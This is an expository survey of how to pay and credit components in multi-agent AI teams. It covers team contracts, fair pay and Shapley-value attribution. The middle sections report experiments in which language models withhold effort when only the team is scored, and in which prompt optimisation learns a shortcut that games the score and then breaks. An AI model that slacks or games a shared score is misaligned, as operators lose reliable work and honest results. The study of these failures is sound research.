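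The smallest shares that make it worthwhile for each component to work when the others do may also allow an equilibrium in which nobody works. Suppose two firms run copies of the same model, and each translates half of a contract. An accepted translation is worth $1 to the operator. The client accepts it 80% of the time if both firms work carefully, 20% if only one does, and never if neither does. Careful work costs each firm 6 cents. When one firm works, the other raises the probability of acceptance by 0.6 if it works too, so a 10% share each is enough, and the operator keeps 64 cents on average. But if one firm is idle, working would raise the other's expected pay by only 2 cents, less than the 6 cents it costs, so both firms being idle is also an equilibrium.

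The operator can rule out the equilibrium in which both firms are idle by paying one firm much more than the other. With a share slightly above 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, the first firm works even if it expects the other to be idle. The second firm knows this, so a share slightly above 0.1 is enough for it. The operator keeps almost 48 cents. With equal shares, both would have to exceed 0.3, because otherwise neither firm would work if it expected the other to be idle, and the operator would keep less than 32 cents. In 2004, the economist Eyal Winter made this argument for paying identical workers unequally. It doesn't matter which firm gets the larger share, as long as both firms know which one it is.

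This reasoning applies when the components reinforce each other. The two retrievers don't need it, because at a cost of 6 cents and a share of 0.2, either would gain 10 cents by searching alone. In a strict pipeline, unequal pay isn't enough. If one component working alone adds nothing to the probability of success, no share of the total makes it worthwhile for that component to work alone. *Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) describes a similar problem for agents with separate tasks. If each agent receives a bonus only when all of them succeed, full effort and no effort can both be equilibria. Paying each agent for its own success would avoid this, but the operator would need to see the separate results.

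*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general safeguard for diminishing returns. Its model lets each component choose among several actions, which makes behaviour harder to predict. In one example, a component picks an expensive action while its partner works but switches to a cheaper one if the partner stops. The paper still constructs contracts under which every equilibrium gives the operator at least a fixed fraction of the best possible profit, and it does so by raising the shares. If no component wants to drop any of its actions under a given set of shares, then paying slightly more than double those shares ensures that every equilibrium produces at least half the intended output.

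### What fair pay costs

Owners may object to unequal shares, and a public buyer may have rules against them. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives an example with two components whose contributions add up. Each costs 5 cents. The first raises the probability of success by 0.5 and the second by 0.25, so the smallest sufficient shares are 0.1 and 0.2. The operator keeps 52.5 cents, but the first component is paid half as much as the second even though it contributes twice as much for the same cost.

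The simplest remedy is to give every component the same share. Each then needs 0.2, and the operator's profit falls to 45 cents, the same as it would make by hiring only the first component.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker test of fairness. A contract passes if neither of two components would gain from swapping shares and then deciding again whether to work. In the example, the second component would stop working if its share fell to 0.1. The first would still gain from the swap, because a share of 0.2 in a project that succeeds half the time leaves it 5 cents after costs, compared with 2.5 cents before, so the original contract fails. Raising the first component's share to about 0.133 makes the contract pass, and the operator keeps 50 cents.

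When returns diminish, the most profitable fair contract always sets a common minimum share and pays more only to components that would otherwise not work. It can earn the operator up to about 1.445 times as much profit as equal pay. The paper also gives an algorithm that guarantees 0.249 of the best fair profit.

Compared with unrestricted pay, equal pay can cost much more. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, find the exact worst case for two components with diminishing returns. If the larger share may be at most B times the smaller, the best unrestricted profit can exceed the best restricted one by a factor of up to

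1 + 1/√(B + 1).

This ratio is about 1.71 for equal pay, 1.5 if one component may receive three times as much as the other, and 1.33 if it may receive eight times as much. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) shows that in larger teams, the worst-case ratio for equal pay grows slowly with the number of components n, in proportion to log n / log log n, even when the contributions add up. It grows because every component has to receive the share needed by the one that is hardest to motivate. If the largest share can instead be up to √n times the smallest, the operator can always keep at least a third of the best unrestricted profit, according to Ding and colleagues.

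These are worst cases, and a team of similar components may lose little or nothing. Feldman and colleagues show that equal pay makes the best contract easier to find when contributions add up, but that for the more complicated kinds of team the problem remains hard even when the best contract pays everyone the same.

### Why a plain share is a safe choice

All the rules so far are linear, meaning they pay a fixed share of the total, sometimes plus a fixed sum. When the system can only succeed or fail, the operator loses nothing by using only linear rules, because any payment after success equals some share of the value. When the total can take many values, the operator could also tie payments to targets or steps. Ray simply assumes a linear rule. The main argument for a linear rule is that the operator rarely knows everything the components could do.

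Gabriel Carroll made the argument for a single worker in 2015. As *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains, the employer in his model knows some of the worker's possible actions, but the worker may have others. The employer judges each contract by the profit it guarantees whatever the unknown actions are. Carroll proved that a linear contract gives the highest guarantee.

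Suppose the operator knows that a component can produce $1 of output at a cost of 25 cents, and offers it half the output. The component can then earn 25 cents after costs, so it will choose another action only if that action earns at least as much. Its half of the output must therefore be worth at least 25 cents, and so must the operator's half. Now suppose the operator instead pays 50 cents whenever the output reaches 60 cents. The component may have a free shortcut that produces exactly 60 cents slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. It would earn more from the shortcut than from producing the $1 of output, and the operator would be left with about 5 cents on average.

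Dai and Toikka (2022) extended this approach to teams. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the worst-case criterion again selects rules that are linear in the joint result. With fixed shares, the owners' payments and the operator's revenue all rise and fall together, so an owner can't increase its own payment by doing something that lowers everyone else's. By contrast, the rule that gave one owner the whole output whenever it fell below $3 looks safe only if the designer overlooks sabotage.

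*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) also finds that a linear rule gives the best worst-case result, but for an operator who knows the average output of every action and not how the output varies around that average. In a team, any rule other than a fixed sum plus a constant share leads to zero effort in the worst case.

The case for a fixed share is weaker if the operator can choose the share at random. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, show that drawing the share from a suitable distribution improves the guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor. They extend the result to Dai and Toikka's model of teams. In the example with one component, a random share between zero and about 62% raises the guaranteed average profit from 25 cents to about 38 cents. This works only if the component's unknown options don't depend on the share drawn.

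The argument for linear rules also depends on the operator knowing little. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) considers an operator that sees each agent's own results and knows that the agents are identical and work independently. If the operator has to offer every agent the same contract, the rule with the best worst-case outcome is no longer linear. With two agents that can each succeed or fail, that rule pays each agent more when the other succeeds.

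## Do language models slack when only the team is scored?

The payment rules so far assume that an owner works out what each choice would earn and picks the best one. A language model that reads its payoffs in a prompt may not do that, and a training program can change a model's behaviour without the model comparing payoffs. Researchers have tested both cases, mostly with teams of two or three models.

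### A game with a costly favour

Malenfant tests stated incentives with a text game in which one agent can pay to protect another. In the two-agent version, each agent owns a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. The value of every option is visible. The right choice is the most valuable safe option, but only the other agent can look up which option is unsafe.

In the query stage, each agent either answers an easy question of its own, which earns it 0.35, or pays a fee, k, to learn the unsafe option in the other agent's case. In the warning stage, an agent that paid can anonymously post what it learned on a public board. In the decision stage, each agent picks an option. A correct pick earns 0.15, and if both agents pick correctly, each receives another 0.50.

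In one episode, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the second agent's are worth 11, 10, 7 and 5. Each agent's most valuable option is unsafe. If both agents query and warn, they pick the options worth 8 and 10, and each ends up with 0.65 minus the fee. If both answer their own questions and pick their most valuable options, each ends up with 0.35.

Suppose the fee is 0.20. If both agents query, each gets 0.45. If neither does, each gets 0.35. If only one queries, it gets −0.20, while its partner gets 0.35 for answering its own question plus 0.15 for the right pick that the warning makes possible, or 0.50 in total. Each agent therefore does better by not querying, whatever the other does, and both end up with less than if they had both queried.

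To separate the incentive from guesses about the partner, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always queries, warns and follows warnings. The model under test also received a varying share, α, of the value of team success, which is worth 1 in total. Querying pays if this share more than covers the fee and the forgone 0.35, so α has to exceed

α* = 0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.20, the boundary is 0.55. An equal split gives the model only 0.50, so a query makes it 0.05 worse off, even though the team gains.

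Malenfant had five large models make 3,015 decisions each, at nine fees, and estimated the share at which each model started to query more than half the time. On average, this threshold was 0.013 away from the predicted boundary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never queried when a query would have left it 0.05 worse off, and always did when a query would have left it 0.05 better off. Nemotron queried in none of 405 decisions just below the boundary and in 404 of 405 just above it. Near the boundary, Sol and Nemotron slacked where the theory predicts a self-interested agent would.

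The other two models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every fee and share. Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions in which querying lowered its own payoff. It answered every test question about the payoffs correctly, so it had not misread them. It sometimes wrote that querying would lower its payoff but that keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice took priority, although such explanations may not reveal what caused it to query.

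Opus's behavior is harder to describe. It queried in 46.3% of the decisions in which querying lowered its payoff, but in only 14.8% of those in which the loss was 0.05, so it must have queried more often when the loss was larger. Neither self-interest nor a steady willingness to accept a lower payoff for the other agent's safety explains this pattern. The small boundary error measures how Opus behaved close to the boundary and is a poor guide to its other choices.

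### When the partner can slack too

Malenfant also let two copies of the same model play the whole game with an equal split. In this version, mutual querying stops being an equilibrium at fees above 0.15. Above 0.30, even two agents that could coordinate would do better not to query. The table gives the percentage of opportunities each model took to query.

| Model | Fee 0 | Fee 0.20 | Fee 0.30 | Fee 0.40 |
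|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 77.8 | 70.0 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 | 13.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Fable 5 | 55.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 48.9 | 31.1 | 20.0 | 24.4 |

All five models queried less as the fee rose, but they behaved differently than they had with the scripted partner. At a fee of 0.20, Sol usually queried, although it would have gained 0.05 by leaving the work to a partner that queried. It had never accepted a loss of that size in the scripted test. Its choices here fit the pair's interest better than each agent's own. Fable, by contrast, had almost always helped the scripted partner even when this lowered its own payoff, but here it nearly stopped querying once the fee reached 0.15. The scripted test states the private payoffs explicitly, which may account for some of the difference. Neither model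 seems to have a fixed tendency to slack that an operator could measure once and rely on.

A low query rate can also have causes other than slacking. As the fee rose from 0 to 0.40, the share of Muse agents that gave a properly formatted answer at every stage fell from 72.2% to 3.3%, and the game counts an unreadable first-stage answer as a decision not to query. Many smaller models failed later in the chain. Gemma-2-2B queried in 77.8% of its opportunities, but a correct warning led to a correct pick in only 9.2%. Eight of the fourteen open-weight models (which anyone can download) never achieved team success, while a program that picked valid actions at random achieved it 11.7% of the time. A monitor that saw only the team's result could not distinguish an agent that withheld effort from one that tried but wrote a useless warning.

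Larger teams make cooperation riskier because the 0.50 bonus requires every member to pick correctly. At the standard fee of 0.10, an agent in a pair gains by querying only if its partner is at least 90% likely to query. In a team of ten, each of the other nine must be almost 99% likely to query. Opus queried in 90% of opportunities in pairs but only 14.7% in teams of ten. Sol still queried 96% of the time in teams of ten. At that rate, the other nine all query in only about 69% of episodes, so an agent concerned only with its own payoff would have stopped querying.

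These results come from a single-author preprint about one small game, with 45 episodes per fee in the runs between two copies. They show that stated payoffs can affect a model's effort, but not how often deployed agents skip useful checks in ordinary work, where prompts rarely state a fee for checking.

### Raising the score by making effort unnecessary

The agents' instructions can also change in response to the total score. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a language model reads records of its own attempts and their scores, then rewrites its instructions. The records show how well each episode went but not which option was unsafe. With Muse, GEPA raised team success from 22.2% to 100%, while queries fell from 51.1% of opportunities to 0.3%.

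The new instructions exploited a regularity in the game. The program that generates the episodes always makes the most valuable option the unsafe one, and three separate optimization runs found the same rule: avoid the most valuable option and take the next one. Malenfant then froze these instructions and changed the regularity. When an option's value no longer indicated whether it was unsafe, team success fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% for Muse with its original instructions. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, team success fell to zero, compared with 100% for Muse with its original instructions. The altered episodes are easier for an agent without the rule because the most valuable option is often or always safe.

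No agent left the work to another, so this was not free-riding. At a fee of 0.10, each agent in a pair that queries earns 0.55. Each agent in a pair that follows the rule can earn 1.00, because both also have time to answer their own questions. GEPA found the behaviour that the total score rewarded. The look-ups were wasted effort as long as the regularity held, but the total score did not show that success had come to depend on that regularity. With Opus, GEPA reached 100% in all three runs. One set of instructions made every agent query, and it kept working after both changes. The other two relied on the rule and failed just as Muse's did.

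Malenfant's remedy, called CREDIT, rewards a query for what it adds to the result. For each training episode, it creates four versions that look identical to the agents but hide different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible values can be right in all four. It then replays each version with and without an agent's query and subtracts the best score without the query from the score with it. The agent's credit is the smallest of the four differences, if that difference is positive and the agent queried in every version. Optimization first improves the instructions for querying, warning and deciding in three separate stages, then improves them together in a final stage.

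With CREDIT, both Muse and Opus queried at every opportunity and succeeded in every test episode, including those with the altered regularities. Teams using a weaker model, OLMo-7B, succeeded in 42.2% of the original episodes, compared with 2.9% after GEPA. However, the credit term probably did little for Opus. When both agents query, the average score is 0.55. If one of them answers its own question instead, the average falls to 0.20 when the partner picks wrongly but rises to 0.775 when the partner happens to pick correctly. The smallest difference (0.55 − 0.775) is therefore negative and the credit is zero, as it was in the final validation of all three Opus prompts. Opus queried 90% of the time before any optimization, and the rest of the gain presumably came from the matched versions and the staged training.

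CREDIT also lowers the total score. On the original episodes, its Muse prompts score 0.55 per agent, while the prompts that rely on the rule score at least 0.65. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, Opus still queried every time, even though replays showed that the queries never improved the score. CREDIT makes agents query reliably, but it doesn't teach them to query only when it is useful. It also requires far more access than a total score does, since the developer has to build and rerun the hidden versions.

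Malenfant also trained some models' weights, but did so by showing them target actions or rewarding them for matching those actions. Those runs therefore don't show what happens when a shared score is the only training signal.

### What a shared reward teaches each model

Suppose a developer updates every component's weights using the total score, R. Each component chooses its own actions, so for component i, with policy π_i, the direction that raises the average total fastest is

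∇_i E[R] = E[R · Σ ∇_i log π_i(action | situation)],

where ∇_i is the gradient with respect to component i's weights and the sum covers only that component's own actions. The other components affect the update only through R. Averaged over enough runs, a shared reward therefore moves each component in a direction that improves the whole system, as long as the others stay as they are.

In a limited number of runs, however, noise from the teammates can hide that direction. Suppose the checker in the question-answering system reads the passages closely in half of the runs and skims them in the other half. The system is right 85% of the time after close reading and 75% of the time after skimming. After 100 runs, the measured difference has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, almost as large as the true difference of 10, and skimming has about a one in ten chance of looking better.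 After 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and skimming is very unlikely to look better.

GRPO removes some of this noise by comparing several attempts at the same question, because an easy question raises all their scores. It doesn't remove luck that differs between attempts, such as the retriever finding the right passage in one but not in another.

The noise also grows with team size. If the total is the sum of n independent parts that vary equally, its variance is n times that of one part. A component in a team of ten then needs ten times as many runs to learn as precisely from the total as from its own part.

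Even an update that is right on average can lead to a poor division of labour. In 2017, well before researchers trained teams of language models, Peter Sunehag and colleagues described a "lazy agent" problem in teams of small game-playing networks. Once one agent has learned something useful, another agent's experiments may disrupt the first and lower the team's reward, so training discourages the second agent from learning.

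### A lazy agent without a motive

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a similar problem in ReMA, a two-agent system for mathematics. One agent plans the solution and reviews progress, and the other is supposed to carry out the reasoning. They take turns, and the only reward depends on whether the final answer is right. Every turn in an attempt receives the same advantage.

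In one example, the task is to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner accounts for the two Ls but not the second E, and calculates 2,520 itself. The reasoning agent returns a blank. The planner then declares the problem finished, and the reasoning agent gives 2,520 as the final answer. After training with a remedy that makes the reasoning agent count the letters, the pair gets the correct answer, 1,260.

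To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues prevented the model from attending to one turn and recorded how much this changed its predictions for the next turn. They quantified the change with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A small change means the turn had little influence on the next one. Both agents had substantial influence before training. After training, the reasoning agent had much less than the planner, and over a longer training run its influence fell almost to zero.

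This measures influence on the next turn, which isn't quite the same as contribution to the answer. A confusing mistake might score higher than a correct calculation that the planner could easily have predicted. The blank replies are more direct evidence that the reasoning agent had stopped contributing.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0%. After ReMA training, it scored 74.4%. Adding a prompt that told the reasoning agent never to give empty or trivial replies raised this to 75.6%, and the remedy raised it to 78.4%. The first three scores differ by at most six problems, and a score near 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of almost two percentage points, so they don't show that training or the prompt affected accuracy. The remedy's four-point gain over ReMA is more substantial.

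Across seven other benchmarks, all in mathematics, ReMA training raised the 7-billion-parameter pair's average score from 50.2% to 52.0%, which also complicates the idea that training made the team worse. But the trained pair did worse than a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO, which averaged 55.1%. With the remedy, the pair averaged 58.4%.

None of this is free-riding in the economist's sense, because the reasoning agent gains nothing by returning a blank and leaving the work to the planner. The two agents are the same network with the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Both receive the full reward for a correct answer, and neither is penalized for writing a longer reply. The shared score is the same whether both agents worked on an answer or the planner reached it alone, so training can settle on either.

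### Does dividing by the number of turns cause it?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the slacking to a detail of the training formula. The version of GRPO used for conversations divides each attempt's update by its number of turns, so that long conversations don't dominate. If a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.5, each turn receives a weight of 0.25 in a two-turn attempt but only about 0.08 in a six-turn attempt. They prove that when two attempts continue from the same point and earn the same reward, a given turn gets a larger update in the shorter one, unless the longer attempt's update was already larger by enough to offset the division. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter, so they conclude that training reinforces this behavior.

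The argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem is about the size of the updates, not their direction. Zhang and colleagues write that a failed short attempt receives a milder penalty than a failed long one, but their formula gives it a harsher one. In GRPO, the advantages in a group of attempts at the same question add up to zero. So if one choice determines whether an attempt is short and lazy or long and active, the update favours the lazy choice only if the lazy attempts succeeded more often. Dividing by the number of turns changes how strongly training favours the more successful behaviour, but in this simple case it doesn't change which behaviour that is.

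Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence by putting the division back into their finished remedy, Dr. MAMR. Accuracy fell on each of the four benchmarks tested, by between 1.6 and 7.5 points. The largest drop, on a test with 40 problems, amounts to three answers. The division therefore seems to harm training, though perhaps not for the reason the theorem suggests, and removing it did not eliminate laziness.

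Dr. MAMR makes two further changes. The first rewards a turn for its influence, which the training program estimates by deleting the turn and measuring how the probability of the next turn changes. Because one attempt gives a noisy estimate, the program averages over turns that express nearly the same idea in other attempts. (The published formula gives influential turns the lower value, presumably because of a sign error.) The second change lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. The program rewards a restart if ignoring those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

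Leaving out the influence reward lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 10 points on the same four benchmarks, and leaving out the restarts lowered it by 1.3 to 5 points. The full remedy also made training more stable. ReMA's average reward on the 7-billion-parameter model fell to zero after 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's did not. The remedy requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so an operator that rents its components and sees only the total could not apply it.

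Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring every turn with a separate model trained to judge mathematical steps. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents exploiting flaws in the judge. But they added the judge's score to the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, rather than to the advantage. This unusual choice may have caused the collapse, so the result isn't strong evidence against scoring individual steps.

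### Separate averages and separate rewards

When the components are separate networks, a developer can reduce some of the noise without learning what each one contributed. Dr. MAS, a 2026 training method, normalizes rewards separately for each agent, which matters when some agents take part in only some of the attempts.

In the earlier example, eight of ten attempts at a question were right, and each success had an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −2. If the system calls the checker only when a draft looks doubtful, and this happens in four attempts, two of which succeed, the checker's advantages average −0.75. The checker's work looks poor only because it received the harder drafts. If the training program instead uses only the four attempts that involved the checker, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

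The shared average doesn't bias the checker's training. Subtracting the same number from all its rewards lowers the value of every possible action equally, so the average direction of the update stays the same. But the shared average makes individual updates more erratic. In this example, the mean square of the advantages is 2.125 with the shared figures and 1 with the checker's own. Some of that gap is a difference in scale, but after correcting for it, the mean square is still about a third larger with the shared figures. Separate averages can't remove the effect of teammates' luck within an attempt, and they don't help with an agent that takes part in every attempt and gets the same reward as the others.

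A developer can also change the reward itself so that contributing pays even when effort is costly. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, do this for language models that work in sequence, each building on earlier output. They start from the public goods game, in which people decide how much to pay towards something that benefits everyone. Unlike the agents in ReMA, each agent here loses reward for the tokens it uses, so free-riding is a real possibility. Agent i's reward is

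R_i = −ℓ_i + γ·c_i²/B + (ρ/n)·C − P (if C < B).

Here ℓ_i is the cost of the agent's tokens, c_i is the score of its own output and C is the score of the final output. B is the pass mark for the task, and P is a penalty applied to every agent if the team fails. The numbers γ and ρ determine how much weight the reward gives to the agent's own score and to the team's.

Liang and colleagues prove that if γ, ρ and P are large enough, the game has only one equilibrium that remains an equilibrium at every step of the sequence, and in it every agent contributes and the team succeeds. One condition is that ρ/n, each agent's share of the team reward, must exceed the highest cost of improving an agent's score by one more point. In training, a developer can make ρ as large as necessary.

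The experiments used three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Qwen3-8B, each of which saw only the output of the one before it. With the new reward, the team's accuracy rose from 79% to 93% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 72% to 78% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For a team of three copies of Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 77% to 94% on GSM8K and from 71% to 78% on MMLU.

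Much of the gain on GSM8K only makes up for the harm done by combining the models. Qwen3-8B, the best single model, scored 92% alone when its prompt included a few worked examples. The team scored much lower than that without the new reward and only one point higher with it. The team had a clearer advantage on MMLU, where the best single model scored 70%. The order of the models also mattered a great deal. When SmolLM2, the smallest, came last, the team's GSM8K score fell to between 66% and 71%, even with the new reward.

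The comparison switches the whole mechanism on or off, so it can't show whether the gains came from the shared reward, the penalty for failure or the reward for each agent's own score. That last reward also requires more than a total score, because the monitor has to evaluate every agent's output separately to calculate c_i. For open-ended tasks such as summarizing text, Liang and colleagues had to train another model to do this.

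## Can a monitor work out contributions from totals alone?

To reward each component for its own contribution, the monitor has to measure that contribution, and it can't do so from a single total. If the question-answering system gets 80% of questions right, the retriever, writer and checker might have contributed 20, 50 and 10 points, or 5, 70 and 5, or any other three numbers that add up to 80. Scoring more questions makes the 80% more precise but doesn't rule out any of these divisions. The monitor has to change the system, and the simplest change is to switch components off and score what remains.

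### How many configurations are enough

Suppose first that contributions simply add. The score of the system with a set S of components running is then

v(S) = v_0 + (the sum of x_i over the components in S),

where v_0 is the score with everything off and x_i is component i's contribution. There are n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 well-chosen configurations are enough. The full system and the n systems that lack one component will do, because x_i is then the drop in score when component i is missing.

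If the monitor chooses configurations poorly, it can't work out some contributions no matter how many runs it makes. For example, if the retriever and the checker always run together, perhaps because one vendor sells them as a bundle, their contributions affect the score only as a sum, and the monitor can't separate them.

Interactions between components increase the number of unknowns. If pairs can help or hinder each other but larger groups have no further effect, a system of n components has 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 unknowns, or 211 for twenty components. If any group can have its own joint effect, the monitor can't deduce one configuration's score from the others, so it has to measure all 2^n configurations.

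Suppose the monitor measures all eight configurations of the question-answering system and finds the following.

| Components running | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Writer | 40 |
| Retriever and writer | 60 |
| Writer and checker | 50 |
| All three | 80 |
| Anything without the writer | 0 |

A monitor that assumed additivity would have tested only the full system and the three configurations that each lack one component. It would have inferred contributions of 30 points for the retriever, 80 for the writer and 20 for the checker. These figures imply that the writer alone gets 30% right, but it gets 40%. They also imply that a system with no components gets −50%. In this case, one more measurement would expose the mistake.

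Many agent teams call some members only when they seem necessary, so their ordinary logs already contain different configurations, but comparing these can be misleading. In the earlier example of ten attempts at a question, the system called the checker only for four doubtful drafts, and two of those attempts ended in right answers. All six attempts without the checker succeeded, so a direct comparison would suggest that the checker lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. According to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, a comparison of logged choices is sound only if both choices sometimes occur in the same situation, and if the choice within each situation is unrelated to how either option would have turned out. Tossing a coin to decide whether to call the checker meets both conditions.

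### Three ways to divide the score

Even with the complete table, the monitor needs a rule for turning eight scores into three credits. Here are the credits under three possible rules, in percentage points.

| Rule | Retriever | Writer | Checker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 80 |
| Removing one at a time | 30 | 80 | 20 | 130 |
| Shapley value | 13.3 | 58.3 | 8.3 | 80 |

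Equal shares use only the total, so they would stay the same if the checker did nothing at all.

Removing one component at a time gives the difference reward,

D_i = v(N) − v(N without i),

where N is the full set of components. It tells an operator how many points the present system would lose if component i alone disappeared, which is what matters when deciding whether to keep it. The three figures add up to more than 80 because points that need several components count once for each of them. With redundant components the sum can fall short instead. If the system had two identical retrievers, removing either one would change nothing, and both would get zero.

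The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages what a component adds over every order in which the components could join the system:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. Three components can join in six orders. The retriever adds nothing in the three orders in which it joins before the writer. It adds 20 points if it joins between the writer and the checker, and 30 in the two orders in which it joins last. The average is (20 + 30 + 30)/6, or 13.3.

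As *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes, this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
- Null player: a component that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the total is the sum of two scores, such as one for history questions and one for science questions, each component's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

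Equal shares break the null-player axiom, and removing one component at a time breaks efficiency.

Splitting the 80 points by which components they require gives the same credits. The writer earns 40 alone. Another 20 appear only when the retriever and the writer both run, 10 only when the writer and the checker both run, and the last 10 only when all three run. The Shapley value divides each amount equally among the components it requires, so the retriever gets half of the 20 and a third of the last 10. This equal division is a convention supported by the axioms.

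A Shapley value therefore doesn't predict the effect of any particular change. The retriever's Shapley value is 13.3 points, but it adds 0, 20 or 30 depending on what else is running. Suppose running it costs as much as 15 points of accuracy are worth. Removing it would save the equivalent of 15 points but lose 30, so the operator should keep it even though its cost exceeds its Shapley value.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation* proposes subtracting each agent's running cost before computing its Shapley value, then training a predictor to estimate the result and using it to decide which agents to contact. With this method, the retriever's net credit would be −1.7, and a program that relied on this figure alone would drop a component worth keeping. The proposed predictor also uses information about which agents are already involved, which might prevent the error.

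Shapley values have an advantage when components duplicate one another. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses them to reward several attempts by one model at the same problem. Attempts that follow the same line of reasoning split the credit for it, whereas under removal they would mask each other's value. (The same property means that a copy of a useful component can claim part of the credit.)

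### What the measurements cost

All these formulas assume that the monitor knows v, but it has to estimate each value from noisy runs. Suppose a component raises accuracy from 78% to 80%, and the monitor makes N independent runs with it and N without it. The standard error of the measured difference is

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22)/N].

A standard error of one point requires an N of about 3,300, so the comparison takes about 6,600 runs. Even then, the true difference is only twice the standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

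Running both configurations on the same questions can take far fewer runs. If the component corrects 3% of answers, spoils 1% and leaves the rest unchanged, about 400 questions, each run twice, give the same precision.

When contributions add, the monitor can also use fewer runs by switching each component on or off at random in every run, so that every run counts toward every comparison. With twenty components that each add two points, measuring the full system and each system that lacks one component takes about 69,000 runs. Random switching takes about 9,600, although accuracy averages only 60% during the test. If contributions don't add, random switching measures each component's average effect across random sets of the others. In the running example, those averages are 12.5, 57.5 and 7.5, which are close to the Shapley values but sum to 77.5.

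Exact Shapley values require too many runs to be practical for large systems. At 3,300 runs per configuration, a system with twenty components would need about 3.5 billion runs. The usual alternative is permutation sampling, in which the monitor adds the components one at a time in a random order, records how much the score changes at each step, and averages over many orders. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that for n components and M orders, the computation is proportional to M·n instead of 2^n.

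Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a limit on the error. If every score lies between 0 and 1, and the monitor runs each configuration in an order just once, then all n estimates are within ε of the true Shapley values with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ 2·ln(2n/δ)/ε².

For twenty components, an error of at most five points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 5,350 orders and 107,000 runs. The number of orders hardly depends on the size of the team. But a five-point error is too large to be useful here, because twenty components sharing 80 points average only four points each. Reducing the guaranteed error to one point takes 25 times as many runs, or about 2.7 million. The bound is a worst case, so fewer runs may be enough in practice.

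### Finding a good team without dividing the credit

An operator that only wants to know which components to run doesn't need to divide the credit among them. It faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose rewards it can learn only by trying them. Each option is a set of at most k of the n components. *Combinatorial Stochastic-Greedy Bandit* (2023) uses "full-bandit feedback" to mean that the operator sees only the reward of the whole set it chose. With semi-bandit feedback, the operator also learns something about individual members, such as how much each one added.

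In 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed a simple method for full-bandit feedback. The operator tries each component alone many times and keeps the one with the best average. It then tries each remaining component alongside that one, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has k components, which it uses from then on. If adding a component never hurts and returns diminish, choosing in this way with exact scores achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Researchers therefore measure such a method by its shortfall from 63% of the best,

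regret = (1 − 1/e)·T·v(best set) − (total reward collected in T rounds).

The regret of this method grows no faster than n^(1/3)·k·T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

Learning is slower when only totals are visible. *Stochastic k-Submodular Bandits with Full Bandit Feedback* (2024) describes a general framework from 2021 whose regret over T rounds grows as T^(1/2) with semi-bandit feedback but as T^(2/3) with full-bandit feedback. At these rates, halving the average loss per round takes four times as many rounds with semi-bandit feedback and eight times as many with totals alone. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2023) proves a lower bound that also contains a term of order n^(1/3)·T^(2/3), for regret measured against a slightly imperfect greedy choice. A better algorithm therefore can't remove most of the slowdown unless there are enough rounds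 to test large groups of components separately. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies the harder case where each set's value can change from round to round, as it might if users began asking different kinds of questions.

These guarantees suit an ensemble of partly redundant models better than a pipeline. In the running example, returns increase, because the retriever adds 20 points when it joins the writer alone but 30 when it joins the writer and the checker. The greedy method still works, choosing the writer first, then the retriever, then the checker. But if the writer scored zero alone, as the other two do, the first round would give the operator no reason to prefer any component.

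### Rewards that preserve the team's goal

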